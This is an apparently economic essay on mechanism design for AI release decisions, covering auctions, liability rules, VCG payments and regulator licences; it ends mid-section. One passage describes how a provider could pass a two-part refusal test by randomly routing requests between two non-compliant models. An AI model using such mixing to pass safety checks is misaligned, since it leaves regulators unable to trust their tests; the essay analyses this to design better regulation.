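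If a delay costs A $300 million and spares B a $700 million loss, A bids $200 million and B bids about $467 million. B wins, delays the release and pays A about $233 million. A ends up about $67 million worse off than if it had released without paying B. Both still do better than under the coin flip, where A's expected loss was $150 million and B's was $350 million.

The auction's rules don't depend on the starting shares, so a developer that owns much more than half will refuse to take part. If stakes are uniformly distributed, the auction works as long as neither share exceeds 57.7%. For less even splits, the developer with the smaller share must pay the other a fixed sum before the bidding starts. If q is 0.25, for example, B could pay A $125 million. The right sum depends on the distribution of stakes. Cramton and colleagues find this disappointing, because the designer probably knows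 that distribution less well than the bidders do.

Many two-person partnerships use an even simpler rule, in which one partner names a price and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at it. This rule is not fully efficient. Suppose A names the price and delaying its release would cost it $300 million. A expects B to have more at stake and to buy, so A does best to value the whole right at $400 million. If the release would cost B $350 million, B sells and A releases, although a delay would have left the pair $50 million better off. On average, such mistakes cost about $10 million per release, less than half the loss from an undivided right.

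### Matching the average efficient decision

A coin flip suits A and B because a delay is worthwhile half the time. Segal and Whinston (2011) generalise this in *A simple status quo that ensures participation (with application to efficient bargaining)*, showing that every party will be willing to join an incentive-compatible mechanism if the status quo is a random draw that produces each decision as often as the mechanism does. For an efficient mechanism, q should therefore equal the share of cases in which a delay is worthwhile.

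A never expects to lose by joining. Suppose A joins but reports a cost drawn at random from the distribution of costs instead of its true cost. If B is honest, the release is delayed exactly as often as under the status quo, and the delays are unrelated to A's true cost. The designer can add a fixed payment so that A's payments average zero over these random reports. A then gets, on average, what the status quo would have given it. Honest reporting is A's best choice, so it gives A at least that much on average.

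With the right status quo, then, developers who already know their stakes will join voluntarily, and nobody has to bind them in advance.

The result assumes independent types and quasi-linear preferences. It also requires values to be either private or interdependent only in a restricted way, which Segal and Whinston call congruence. This last condition could fail if A's test results are evidence about B's loss.

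If the status quo is a fixed compromise instead of a random draw, Segal and Whinston's result also requires the total surplus to be convex in the decision. For example, if the law imposes a fixed one-month delay instead of an even chance of no delay or a two-month delay, the one-month delay must be worth no more to the pair than the average value of the other two outcomes.

Safety testing may well violate this. If the first month of tests finds most of the serious faults, one month is worth more than that average. The compromise would then be a fairly good outcome in itself, so A and B would have less to gain from a deal, and there would no longer be a guarantee that both will join.

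The right value of q also changes when the developers are unequal. Suppose B's loss is uniform between zero and $4 billion, while A's cost still never exceeds $1 billion. A delay is then worthwhile seven times in eight. By the same calculation, efficient bargaining is possible for q between about 59% and 95%. The coin flip now falls short by about $42 million per release.

An authority choosing q would therefore need only a rough idea of how often a delay is worthwhile. In the original example, it could be wrong by almost 29 percentage points in either direction. But in the second example, an authority that treated A and B as equals would be wrong by more than the range allows. Frontier developers differ a lot in revenue and in how much their rivals' accidents would hurt them, so errors of this size seem quite possible.

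### Leaving the right unassigned

If no law settles whether B may block A's release, the outcome without a deal depends on what a court would decide, which could be as uncertain as a coin flip. As Ayres and Talley point out, an uncertain rule can help the parties trade, provided both are equally uncertain about the consequences.

The parties may instead disagree about their chances. Suppose each thinks it would win in court with probability r. The same kind of calculation shows that A and B can bargain efficiently only if r is no higher than about 58%. If each is 70% sure of winning, voluntary bargaining without a subsidy cannot always reach the efficient outcome, because both expect too much from going to court. Legal costs would make settling more attractive, though they might matter little to a well-funded developer.

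Evidence from environmental disputes suggests that such disagreements are common. Deryugina and colleagues found both disputes over who held the right and substantial uncertainty over whether courts would enforce it. They argue that when the parties fail to settle before a costly trial, poorly specified rights are the more likely explanation. A government that wants to divide the right to decide on a release would probably do better to announce each party's odds of holding it than to leave the law vague.

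### Releasing on payment of a fixed sum

Dividing a right by lottery is unusual, but a liability rule also divides a right. If A may release as long as it pays B a fixed sum, A has an option to release and B has a right to compensation if A does.

Ayres and Talley argue that such a rule makes B reveal information. Suppose the fixed sum is $500 million. If B's loss is $800 million, it will offer A money not to use its option. If B's loss is only $200 million, it might offer A permission for less, perhaps $400 million, in case A's cost is too low to justify paying the full sum. B's offer shows whether its loss is above or below $500 million, and this narrower range makes it easier to agree.

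They also argue that the sum should be the same whatever B's actual loss. Many legal scholars had favoured damages tailored to the victim's loss, because tailoring imitates the terms the parties would have agreed. But B knows its own loss better than A does, so with tailored damages B would also know better than A what a release would cost A. That would give B a new advantage in the negotiation and make a deal less likely.

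Kaplow and Shavell (1995), in *Do Liability Rules Facilitate Bargaining?*, replied that revealing information has uncertain effects on bargaining. They argued that liability rules have the simpler advantage of giving a better result when bargaining fails. Under such a rule, A would then release only if its cost of waiting was higher than the fixed sum, so the decision would at least reflect that cost. Under an undivided right, a failed negotiation leads to the same decision whatever c and v are.

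The two-developer example mostly supports Kaplow and Shavell. Segal and Whinston work out the best possible bargaining under a liability rule with uniform values. No fixed sum achieves full efficiency, but the best one equals B's average loss, $500 million. The table shows how much the pair loses per release, relative to the first best, under different starting rights.

| Starting right | Loss with no bargaining | Loss with the best possible bargaining |
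|---|---|---|
| A may release freely, or B may block | $167 million | $26 million |
| A coin flip decides, and any deal precedes it | $167 million | 0 |
| A may release on paying B $500 million | $42 million | $7 million |
| A may release on paying B $840 million | $99 million | $33 million |

With a fixed sum of $500 million, bargaining captures 84% of the gains that remain, the same share as with an undivided right. The fixed sum therefore does better than the undivided right only because it gives a better result when A and B don't agree.

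The last row shows that a better fallback doesn't always lead to a better final outcome. With a fixed sum of $840 million, A rarely uses its option, but when it does, B usually receives more than it loses. Both developers therefore expect slightly more if the talks fail than they would if B could simply block, so each demands more from a deal. Segal and Whinston prove that, for any distribution of values, a sum close enough to either extreme does worse than the undivided right it resembles. With uniform values, any positive sum below about $280 million, or between about $720 million and $1 billion, is worse than no liability rule.

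A court could be wrong by more than $200 million in either direction and still improve on an undivided right. Segal and Whinston also computed the best sum for a range of other distributions and found that it was always very close to the victim's average loss, though they could not prove that this holds in general.

They also find that when a polluter harms several people and an intermediary subsidises the bargaining, the subsidy is smallest if total damages equal the total expected harm but go entirely to one victim. Paying every victim would make each a separate party that could hold out for more. A law that compensated only one of A's rivals, or one injured hospital out of fifty, would be hard to defend, so the best liability rule for bargaining is unlikely to be politically acceptable when many people are at risk.

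### Could a law define and check these rights?

An unrestricted right to release is the easiest right to define, and it is close to what frontier developers have had. There is nothing to check until A sells B a delay. B must then confirm that A is holding the model back, which is simple for a public launch but harder if A gives the model to a few customers or uses it internally. The contract would have to specify which of these count as a release.

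If the law creates a right to block a release, it must also say who holds that right. If six rivals could each veto a release, A would have to buy six permissions, and each rival could hold out for a larger share. A rival also benefits from A's delay in ways unrelated to safety, such as by winning A's customers. Those benefits are part of v, and a court could not easily separate them from a fear of accidents. The law could give the right to a public body instead, but if that body may not accept payment for its consent, it can only grant or refuse permission, so A cannot bargain with it.

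Segal and Whinston show that if the law must give the whole right to one of two developers, giving it to the one with more at stake on average minimises the subsidy needed for efficiency. The choice would be the same if the two could not bargain at all.

A lottery over delays would be fairly easy to define. After a period in which developers may make deals, each new frontier model could enter a draw with even odds of a two-month delay. Anyone could check the result if the draw used a public source of random numbers. But the law would need a strict definition of a new model, because a developer that entered three nearly identical versions separately would have a seven in eight chance that at least one escaped the delay.

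The public might also object to leaving the release of a dangerous model to chance. A fixed one-month delay for every model would be easier to defend and to check, though it depends on the convexity condition, which may not hold.

A review based on evidence differs from a lottery, even if it delays half of all models, because A has seen its own test results and can predict the reviewer's decision better than B can. Ayres and Talley warn against this kind of unequal knowledge of the odds. Choosing which models to review at random would have the same problem if the delay depended on what the reviewer found.

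A right to release on payment of set damages works best if A owes the money at release, whatever happens afterwards. The payment is then easy to verify, and nobody has to prove that a particular model caused a particular harm. The sum is difficult to choose because rivals' losses from a rare but severe accident are hard to estimate, and an error of a few hundred million dollars would be small compared with some of the harms people fear. The rule also depends on A being able to pay.

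All of these rights would be much harder to apply to what developers do with unreleased models. An authority could not run a lottery or collect a payment for the use of systems it doesn't know about.

### Lobbying over the allocation

Developers would have strong reasons to fight over the starting allocation. In the two-developer example, A is on average $500 million per release better off if it starts with the right than if B does, even when both bargain as well as private information allows. Splitting the right efficiently, instead of giving all of it to either developer, would gain the pair only $26 million per release. Each developer therefore has about nineteen times as much to gain from winning the whole right as the pair has from splitting it efficiently, and they could easily spend more on lobbying than the split would gain them.

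The incentive persists within the range where bargaining is efficient. If A and B share the gains from their deal equally, lowering q from 0.5 to 0.4 makes A about $50 million better off per release at B's expense. A would tell the authority that delays are rarely worthwhile, B would tell it the opposite, and only they know the stakes. Their private information, which the division was meant to deal with, would then distort the choice of q.

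Applying one rule to all developers would reduce the conflict somewhat, since each would sometimes be A and sometimes B. A developer that released models often would still want a low q, while one that had fallen behind would want a high q.

The authority could also base q on how often developers had agreed to delay in the past. But a developer that expected this would refuse some worthwhile delays now to get a lower q later. Fixing q for several years would remove that incentive and leave fewer occasions for lobbying, but q could fall outside the workable range as models became more dangerous or delays more expensive.

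## What a licensing authority can achieve by asking developers to report what they know

Dividing the right to release leaves the decision with A and B, who will fight over the division. A licensing authority could instead ask A how much it would lose from a delay, ask B how much loss the delay would spare it, and then decide whether A may release.

Myerson recounts that mechanism design grew out of an inconclusive debate among economists about a larger version of this choice, between socialism and capitalism. Economists could use price theory to show that free markets are efficient under some conditions, but not that a command economy would do worse. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that they should compare institutions by how well they communicate information scattered among many people. By that standard, the authority starts at a disadvantage to the developers because it knows neither c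 nor v.

### Copying a private bargain

An ideal authority can still do at least as well as any private negotiation. "Ideal" means it seeks the largest total gain, announces its rule in advance, sticks to it and keeps each report confidential. Real authorities may be badly informed, captured by the companies they regulate or unable to keep their promises, so the ideal case gives an upper limit on what licensing can achieve.

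The argument uses the revelation principle. The authority can ask for c and v, calculate the offers that A and B would have made in the best equilibrium of the sealed-offer procedure, and order a delay whenever B's offer is at least as high as A's. B then pays A the average of the two offers, which is

(c + v)/3 + 1/6.

Since neither developer wanted to make a different offer in the negotiation, neither has a reason to lie to the authority. The authority can copy any other procedure in the same way.

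Taking the reports at face value would work much less well. In Myerson's example of a sale, the split-the-difference plan has an equilibrium in which eager traders claim to be reluctant 60% of the time. Trade then happens in 36% of cases, although it would benefit both sides in 75%. A licensing office that simply compared the developers' own estimates would encourage the same misreporting.

An authority that copies the best private bargain also does no better than that bargain. If A and B may refuse to take part and the authority adds no public money, Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem limits the authority just as it limits a private mediator.

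### What compulsion adds

The authority's main advantage is that it can make A and B take part. Myerson points out that participation constraints represent the initial property rights, since nobody has to accept less than they could keep without a deal. An authority that overrides these constraints takes away something A or B was free to keep. But it no longer has to ensure that every possible type of developer gains, a requirement that made full efficiency unaffordable.

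The table compares expected gains with those from always releasing, assuming that A starts with the right and the authority breaks even.

| What the authority can do | Expected gain per release |
|---|---|
| Decide without asking A and B | 0 |
| Ask A and B, who may refuse to take part | $141 million |
| Ask A and B, and compel them to take part | $167 million |
| Observe c and v directly | $167 million |

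The first row is zero because c and v have the same average, so a blanket delay does no better than blanket permission. Most of the gain comes from using the developers' information, which a private bargain also uses. Compulsion adds the last $26 million. A voluntary bargain could add the same amount if the right were split well, but someone would have to find that split, whereas compulsion works whoever starts with the right.

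### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism

The authority needs payments that make honest reporting each developer's best choice. The standard solution is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. The authority chooses the decision with the highest total reported value. It then pays each party the total value that the others report for that decision, minus a charge that doesn't depend on the party's own report. Each party's payoff therefore rises and falls with the total gain, so each wants the authority to find the best decision.

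The mediator who collected c from B and paid v to A was using this mechanism without any extra charges. Under it, each developer does best by reporting honestly, whatever the other reports and whatever it believes about the other. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved that, under fairly general conditions, only VCG payments make honesty best in this way while also producing efficient decisions. In *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet restate this theorem and explain that these payments usually leave the authority with a budget problem.

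The authority loses v − c on each delay, which averages $167 million per release. If it can compel participation, it can recover this loss by charging each developer a fixed fee of about $83 million per release. But the budget then balances only on average. If a delay costs A nothing and saves B $1 billion, the authority still pays out $833 million more than it collects.

No choice of charges balances the budget every time. A's charge may depend only on v, and B's only on c. To balance the budget, the two charges would have to total v − c when A delays and zero when it releases. If c and v can each be 0 or 1, the charges must total 1 when c is 0 and v is 1, and 0 in the other three cases. The totals for the two cases in which c and v differ then add up to 1, and the totals for the two cases in which they are equal add up to 0. This is impossible, because both sums contain the same four charges.

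The authority could avoid a deficit by charging each developer for the loss it imposes on the other. A would pay v to release, and B would pay c for a delay. The authority would always collect the smaller of the two amounts, which averages $333 million. It could keep this money for public use, but if it returned exactly what it collected from each release, the developers would again have reasons to lie.

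Developers could also collude. In the version without extra charges, A could report a cost of zero while B reported a loss of $1 billion. The authority would order a delay, collect nothing from B and pay A $1 billion, which the two could share. This risk seems serious because there are only a handful of frontier developers and they would deal with the authority repeatedly.

### Payments based on expected effects

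In 1979, Kenneth Arrow and, separately, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet published a solution to the budget problem. Each party receives a payment equal to the average effect of its report on the others, instead of the effect implied by their actual reports. Pratt and Zeckhauser's *Incentive-based Decentralization* calls these "expected-externality payments".

If A reports c, it will delay whenever v is higher. The average benefit to B, counting a release as zero, is (1 − c²)/2, so A receives this amount. If B reports v, it causes a delay whenever c is lower, which costs A v²/2 on average, so B pays this amount. To balance the budget, B also pays A's share. B therefore pays A

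(1 − c²)/2 + v²/2,

whether or not A delays. B can't reduce the first part by lying, because it depends only on A's report.

To check that A will be honest, suppose its cost is c but it reports r. It then delays with probability 1 − r, and the part of its payment that depends on B's report averages 1/6. Its expected gain is

(1 − r²)/2 + 1/6 − c(1 − r) = (1 − c)²/2 + 1/6 − (r − c)²/2.

Only the last term depends on r, and it is a loss unless r equals c. If a delay costs A $300 million and it claims $500 million, for example, it loses $20 million on average. The same calculation for a B that reports s gives

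v²/2 − 1/3 − (s − v)²/2,

so B also does best to be honest. Every worthwhile delay happens, and the authority needs no public money. Since all the payments are between A and B, the two can't collude to take money from the public either.

However, B often loses by taking part. An honest B expects to gain v²/2 − 1/3, which is negative unless v is above about 0.82, so B would refuse to join 82% of the time if it could. For example, if a delay would cost A $700 million and save B $300 million, B pays A $300 million and A releases anyway.

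The total shortfall is the same as under VCG. If developer B had nothing at stake, it would need $333 million to join. If developer A had the highest possible cost, it would expect to gain $167 million, and the authority can't take more than that from A without giving high-cost developers a reason to refuse. In billions of dollars, the shortfall is therefore 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6. The two mechanisms have the same shortfall because efficient decisions and honest reporting fix how much more one type of developer must gain than another, so on average the payment rules can differ only by fixed sums.

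A fixed sum changes who loses. If A returns $250 million to B, the result is the same as under the contract that A and B could have signed before learning their stakes, and the losers are an A with a high cost or a B with little at stake. A law can serve the same purpose as that early contract because it can bind developers before they know what a particular release will involve, without needing each of them to sign.

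The mechanism can also apply beyond companies. In *Regional externalities and efficient decentralization under incomplete information*, d’Aspremont and Gérard-Varet use similar methods to redistribute costs among regions that affect one another.

Unlike VCG payments, expected-externality payments depend on the parties' beliefs. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet call their assumption of independent beliefs very restrictive, because it implies that everyone knows what everyone else believes. They show that a weaker condition is enough when each party has finitely many possible types, but the authority must still know the beliefs to set the payments. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, warns that a mechanism can be incentive compatible under one set of beliefs and fail under another.

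It can fail badly in the two-developer example. Suppose the authority still treats v as uniform between zero and $1 billion, but A has learned that v is uniform between $500 million and $1 billion. A now does best to report a cost of zero if its true cost is below $500 million, and $1 billion if its true cost is higher. With a true cost of $600 million, A would secure its release by claiming $1 billion, even though a delay would be worthwhile four times in five. Under VCG payments, A would still have done best to report its true cost.

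### The price of information

An information rent is the gain a party keeps because others don't know its type. If money can be transferred freely, the rent only moves wealth from one party to another. The authority has reason to change the decision itself because of the rent when public money is costly to raise or when it can't fine developers enough.

To isolate the effect of A's private information, suppose everyone knows that a delay is worth $800 million to others. If A is free to refuse a delay, the authority can offer it $800 million to wait. A accepts whenever waiting would cost it less than that, so every worthwhile delay happens, and A's rent averages $320 million per release.

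Now suppose each dollar of public money costs society $1.30, because taxes discourage work and investment. If the authority offers a price p, A accepts with probability p, and the expected net benefit in billions of dollars is

0.8p − p²/2 − 0.3p².

This is highest at a price of $500 million. If the authority knew the cost of a delay, c, and paid exactly that, it would buy any delay costing up to about $615 million. It deliberately gives up delays costing between $500 million and about $615 million, because it would also have to pay a higher price to developers that would have accepted less.

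The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits Myerson with pioneering the use of the revelation principle in areas such as regulation, and cites his 1982 work with David Baron. In their model, a regulator doesn't know a company's costs and values a dollar of company profit less than a dollar of benefit to consumers. It therefore accepts some inefficiency to reduce the extra profit the company earns from its private knowledge of those costs. Laffont and Jean Tirole later derived a similar trade-off from the cost of raising public money, in a model where the regulator also couldn't observe the company's effort.

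If delays can vary in length, the authority can offer a menu of delays and payments. Suppose each month of delay costs A either $100 million or $200 million, with equal probability. The first three months are worth $500 million, $280 million and $150 million to others, and any further month is worth less than $100 million. A should wait three months if its monthly cost is low and two if it is high. But a low-cost A could claim to have high costs, collect $400 million to cover two months at the high rate, and keep $200 million of it. The authority must therefore let a low-cost A keep $200 million for reporting its costs truthfully.

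If the authority asks a high-cost A to wait only one month, the low-cost A's rent falls to $100 million. Across both types, the shorter delay loses an average of $40 million in benefits net of A's costs. But it also reduces payments by $150 million, which saves society $45 million when each public dollar costs $1.30. The authority therefore shortens the high-cost A's delay, even though the second month is worth more than it costs.

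The best contract may distort effort differently when developers' efforts help one another. Lockwood (1999) studies contracts for agents whose output depends partly on each other's effort. The best contract makes low-cost agents work more than they would in the first best, where costs are known, and high-cost agents work less. Shared safety research might fit this model, since one developer's work can make another's more productive.

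An authority that can compel developers needs less public money. Instead of paying developer A $800 million to delay, it could charge A $800 million for releasing immediately. A would make the same choice, and the public would pay nothing.

This fails if the law caps the charge at $500 million, or if A has no more than that to lose. A would release whenever waiting would cost it more than $500 million. The authority could add a $300 million reward for waiting, but most of it would go to developers that would have waited anyway. The reward would cost $240 million per release on average, while the extra delays would be worth only $45 million. Raising the money would by itself waste $72 million.

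Limited penalties also make it harder to motivate careful work that the authority can't observe. Myerson describes a project that costs $100 and returns $240 if it succeeds. A diligent manager succeeds half the time, while one who abuses the position succeeds a quarter of the time but gains $30 privately. To keep the manager diligent, success must leave them at least $120 better off than failure. If they can lose only their own assets, society must leave them an expected rent of $60 minus those assets. The project's expected profit is only $20, so society loses money on any manager with assets below $40.

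Forcing someone to manage the project under threat of a $120 punishment for failure would remove the rent, but Myerson calls this a terrible solution. He concludes that ownership encourages effort that others can't observe but makes people less willing to share information honestly, while collective control tends to do the reverse. An authority that took away most of a developer's stake in its models might get more honest reports but less careful safety work.

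### When A's information is about danger to others

Compulsion and unlimited money are not enough when values are interdependent. Suppose A's release would cost B $200 million if the model is fairly safe and $800 million if it is dangerous. The two cases are equally likely, and only A's test results show which is true. A's own cost of delay, c, is still private and uniformly distributed, and doesn't depend on the results. An efficient authority would order a delay whenever c is less than the cost of the release to B.

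If the authority paid A these amounts for a delay, A would always claim that its model was dangerous. The authority could charge a fixed fee for that claim. If delay cost A nothing, a fee of $600 million would stop it from lying. But if A's model were dangerous and delay cost it $500 million, the same fee would lead A to call the model safe and release it. Cutting the fee to $300 million would make A willing to tell the truth in that case, but if its model were safe and delay cost it nothing, A would gain $300 million by claiming danger.

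Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, show that more complicated fees can't solve this problem. Two developers with the same cost c but different test results would value every offer equally, so they must have the same expected gain, or one would copy the other's report. How quickly that gain falls as c rises depends on how often A has to delay. If the gains are equal at every cost, the chances of a delay must be equal too, so the decision can't depend on the test results.

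In this example, the authority does best by using B's average loss of $500 million and ignoring what A says about danger. The expected gain is then $125 million per release, compared with $170 million if the authority knew the results. Giving the authority more power over A wouldn't help, because Jehiel and Moldovanu's result doesn't assume voluntary participation or a balanced budget.

A dangerous model may also hurt A, through lost customers or lawsuits. A's test results then affect its own payoff, but efficiency still requires a condition that Jehiel and Moldovanu call congruence. When a party has separate information about each option, the relative effects of that information must be the same on its own payoff as on everyone's total payoff. Suppose bad test results that cost A $1 cost everyone together $5, while news about the cost of waiting affects only A, so a $1 loss to A is also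 a $1 loss in total. The ratio of the two effects is 1 to 1 for A but 5 to 1 for the total, so the condition fails. The condition holds only by coincidence, apart from special cases such as purely private values.

If A's private information is a single number, a weaker condition is enough. News that makes a delay more attractive to A must also make it more attractive overall. Test results alone might meet this condition if they were bad news for both A and B, but A also knows its own cost of delay. When A can only release or wait, the authority can learn how much A prefers one to the other, but not whether this is because of A's cost of delay or the danger.

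These results assume that each party's information is independent. Correlation could help, especially if others already know much of what A knows. In *Informational size and two-stage mechanisms*, McLean and Postlewaite study agents who are "informationally small", meaning roughly that each agent's information adds little to what the others collectively know. Small changes to VCG payments can then restore the incentive to report honestly. They also describe a procedure that first collects and publishes the information that matters to everyone, then uses VCG payments for what remains private. A frontier developer with an unreleased model is probably not informationally small, though it would come closer if outside evaluators could run the same tests.

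### Payments after the outcome

Another solution is to delay the final payments until the parties have observed how the decision affected them. *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Mezzetti, 2004) shows that efficiency is possible under this arrangement. In the example, the authority could let A release and later charge it whatever B lost. If A knew that its model would cause an $800 million loss, it would expect to pay that amount and would release only if waiting cost it more. A would have no reason to misstate its test results, because the charge would depend on B's actual loss.

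B would have to report its loss afterwards. If B received A's payment, it would exaggerate the loss, so the authority should collect the money and keep B's own payment independent of its report. B would then gain nothing directly by lying, but it would also have no strong reason to be accurate, and it might want a rival to pay more. Audits would help when the losses are easy to measure.

Payments made after the outcome don't remove the need to compel participation. *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values* (Kunimoto and Zhang, 2020) gives an example in which a two-stage mechanism of this type produces efficient and honest trade but never guarantees that both sides will want to take part.

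Mezzetti's approach could suit fraud, service failures and limited cyberattacks, where victims can measure their losses and the developer can pay. It would fail for a catastrophe. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and A can pay at most $10 billion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but A expects to pay no more than $100 million. If waiting would cost A $300 million, it would release the model. After a severe enough disaster, there might also be nobody left to report losses or collect payments.

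Charging A before the release would avoid this problem, but the charge would have to reflect a danger that only A knows about. The authority would therefore need evidence that doesn't depend on what A reports. The licences that Singh and colleagues propose use such evidence by tying what a provider may earn to its model's observed behaviour.

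## Licence designs proposed for AI developers with hidden information

A regulator that can't trust a developer's account of its model can still observe how the model behaves. Singh and colleagues design licences for a regulator that can observe only this behaviour, with no access to the model's weights, training data or training methods. The regulator aims for what they call the perfect market outcome, in which every provider whose model complies with the rules chooses to enter the market and every other provider chooses to stay out.

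### Licences that keep non-compliant providers out

Providers pay an entry fee for a licence from the regulator's menu. Each licence sets how much the provider may earn for each possible set of test results, up to a cap. In the simplest kind, a provider earns the full cap if its model passes a test and nothing if it fails.

Suppose the fee is $15 million and the cap is $250 million. If a model that breaks the rules has at most a 6% chance of passing, its provider expects to earn no more than 0.06 × 250 = $15 million, so it has no reason to enter. A provider whose model meets the rules will enter if its chance of passing is above 6%. The test can therefore be quite noisy, because providers know their own models and the regulator only has to set a fee and cap that deter those whose models break the rules.

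An ordinary statistical test does not account for these incentives. Suppose the regulator accepted a 5% rate of false passes but charged a fee of only $5 million. A provider of poor models would expect to earn $12.5 million from each one it submitted, so it would submit as many as it could, and one in twenty would pass.

The regulator can also adjust the licence's value after each test case. Suppose the rule requires a model to refuse more than 90% of dangerous requests. The licence starts at $15 million, gains 5% each time the model refuses and loses 45% each time it doesn't. For a model that refuses exactly 90% of the time, these changes cancel out on average. For one that refuses 98%, the licence grows by about 4% per request until it nears the cap, and for one that refuses 80%, it shrinks by 5%. Providers can choose the size of the bet. Singh and colleagues show that, with enough test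 cases, such licences attract compliant providers and deter noncompliant ones.

The main result is that a regulator can achieve the perfect market outcome in this way if and only if the rule's non-compliant distributions of evidence form a closed, convex set, known as a credal set. Convexity means that any random mixture of non-compliant models is also non-compliant.

Many sensible rules can be passed by randomly mixing models that each fail them. Suppose a model must refuse more than 85% of requests for help with cyberattacks and more than 85% of requests for help with biological weapons. One model refuses 95% of the cyberattack requests and 80% of the biological weapons requests, and another does the reverse, so both fail. But a provider that sends each request to one of the two at random, with equal probability, refuses 87.5% of both kinds and passes without having improved either model.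 The same problem can arise with any checklist that requires passing every item.

If the regulator treated all such mixtures as non-compliant, it would also have to reject single models with the same refusal rates, because it sees only behaviour. A provider could mix a model that refuses 100% of one kind of request and 85% of the other with one that has the reverse rates, so the regulator would have to require an average above 92.5%. This would exclude a model that refuses 90% of both kinds, even though it meets the original rule.

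Alternatively, the regulator could set a minimum average refusal rate, which it can enforce exactly. But a model could then make up for weak biological safeguards with strong cyber ones. For risks this severe, excluding some acceptable models seems the lesser problem. Mixing also may not always be evasion, because a service that refuses 87.5% of both kinds of request satisfies the rule as written.

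In the first of three experiments by Singh and colleagues, a simulated provider mixed three prohibited patterns of behaviour in equal parts. A regulator that compared the mixture with each pattern separately granted a licence, but one that also prohibited mixtures of them did not.

The second used models that classify birds in photographs as landbirds or waterbirds. In the training photographs, 95% of waterbirds appeared against water, so a model could do well by relying on the background. The fee was 15 and the cap was 250. After 300 calibration samples, the licence of a model trained to rely less on backgrounds grew to the cap. The licence of a conventionally trained model never recovered the fee. The difference came mainly from hard cases, such as waterbirds on land.

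The third experiment simulated a fairness rule that required the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions to be below 0.6. Compliant providers took part only when their gap was about 0.45 or less, so some that met the rule would have stayed out. All three experiments are much simpler than a safety test of a frontier model.

The design also assumes that providers know how their models will perform and care about what the licence lets them earn. A developer that wants a model for internal research, or to get ahead of a rival, might accept the loss of earnings. The licence rule is fixed in advance, so it doesn't depend on how A's loss from delay compares with B's loss, and someone must decide separately how much safety to require.

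### Menus that sort developers by risk

In 2026, the economist Roland Fryer argued for menus that lead AI firms to reveal their risk. Such menus offer options whose appeal depends on how dangerous the developer thinks its model is.

Suppose a release might cause $1 billion of harm, and only the developer knows whether the chance is 2% or 10%. The authority lets the developer either pay a $60 million fee before release and owe nothing more, or pay no fee and be liable for all the harm if it occurs. At a 2% risk, the expected cost of liability is $20 million, so the developer chooses liability. At a 10% risk, the expected cost is $100 million, so it pays the fee. The authority can therefore infer the risk from the developer's choice.

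Getting developers to reveal their risk becomes harder once the authority acts on their choice. If it orders extra tests whenever a developer picks the fee, and the tests cost the developer $50 million, the high-risk developer would pay $110 million in total. It would choose liability instead and keep its risk hidden. Cutting the fee to $40 million would lower the total to $90 million, so the high-risk developer would pick the fee.

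But if the developer could pay at most $200 million in damages, accepting liability would cost it only $20 million on average, and the authority would have to pay it at least $30 million to choose the tests. Menus therefore work best when the possible harm is small compared with the developer's assets.

The choice from a menu of licences also reveals only what the developer believes about its model's safety, so a developer that wrongly considers its model safe makes the same choice as one that is right.

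### When developers and regulators disagree about danger

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study developers that expect less harm to the public than the regulator does. Both sides are sincere, and neither changes its mind because the other disagrees. The regulator can't observe how much harm a particular developer expects.

If everyone had the same beliefs about the risk, a tax equal to the harm that actually occurred would lead the developer to the best choice for society. But an optimistic developer expects too small a tax. Suppose a release is worth $300 million, and the regulator sees a 5% chance of $10 billion in harm, for an expected loss of $500 million. A developer that puts the chance at 1% expects a tax of only $100 million, so it releases the model, even if it could afford the full $10 billion.

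The regulator could instead charge its own estimate of $500 million before the release. This would stop the release but wouldn't lead to the right amount of testing. In the model, a developer can first test by releasing to a limited number of users. An optimistic developer expects good results more often, so it overvalues the test and includes too many users.

A numerical version of their model shows how costly this can be. Suppose a country has 100 million people, a test on 1 million of them is certain to be informative, and a test on a fraction m of that million is informative with probability √m. The regulator expects useful results to be worth $100 million later, and each test user to suffer a net loss of $100. It wants to maximise, in millions of dollars,

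100√m − 100m.

The best value of m is 1/4, which means testing on 250,000 users for an expected net benefit of $25 million. A developer that expects useful results to be worth $200 million, and pays a tax covering the immediate harm, will test on the full million users, which the regulator estimates would have no net benefit.

A higher tax on more optimistic developers could correct this, but they would then pretend to be pessimistic. A single rate per user would suit the average developer but be wrong for most others.

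Guerreiro and colleagues propose a licence with two stages:

1. The regulator permits a full release if it expects the benefits to exceed the harm. Otherwise, it allows a test on a limited number of users.
2. Once the results are in, the regulator either permits a wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the model.

The regulator doesn't need to know what developers believe because the model assumes they are all at least as optimistic as the regulator. Each developer therefore wants to test on at least as many users as the limit allows, and tests on exactly that number. In the example, the limit is 250,000 users whatever the developer believes. A developer more worried than the regulator might test on fewer users, and the limit wouldn't correct this.

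The licence's advantage comes from fixing the number of users, which a sufficiently complicated tax could also do. Guerreiro and colleagues describe a tax that takes all of a developer's revenue if the developer departs from the efficient choice, which in practice would work as a licence. They also note Joshua Gans's 2025 finding that taxes set in advance can be fully efficient in a model without privately held beliefs.

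Developers sometimes restrict their own releases. Guerreiro and colleagues cite the limited release of Claude Mythos that Anthropic announced in April 2026 through Project Glasswing. In their model, developers who are exposed to the harm themselves may voluntarily use limited releases as tests, but would include more users than is best for society.

Guerreiro and colleagues measure social welfare using the regulator's beliefs, which is the main weakness of their result. If the developer is right about the risk, the licence can impose unnecessary limits, at least until the test resolves the disagreement. They accept that taxes on actual harm work better when developers know much more than regulators and the two sides largely agree. Those conditions are nearly the opposite of the disagreement between Hinton and LeCun, but they might describe ordinary software faults fairly well.

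### An auction that rewards exceeding the standard

A two-stage licence gives a developer little reason to make its model safer once the regulator is willing to permit its release. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reward for making a model safer than the licence requires. The regulator can't see how much each developer values a release or the reward, but everyone knows the range of likely values.

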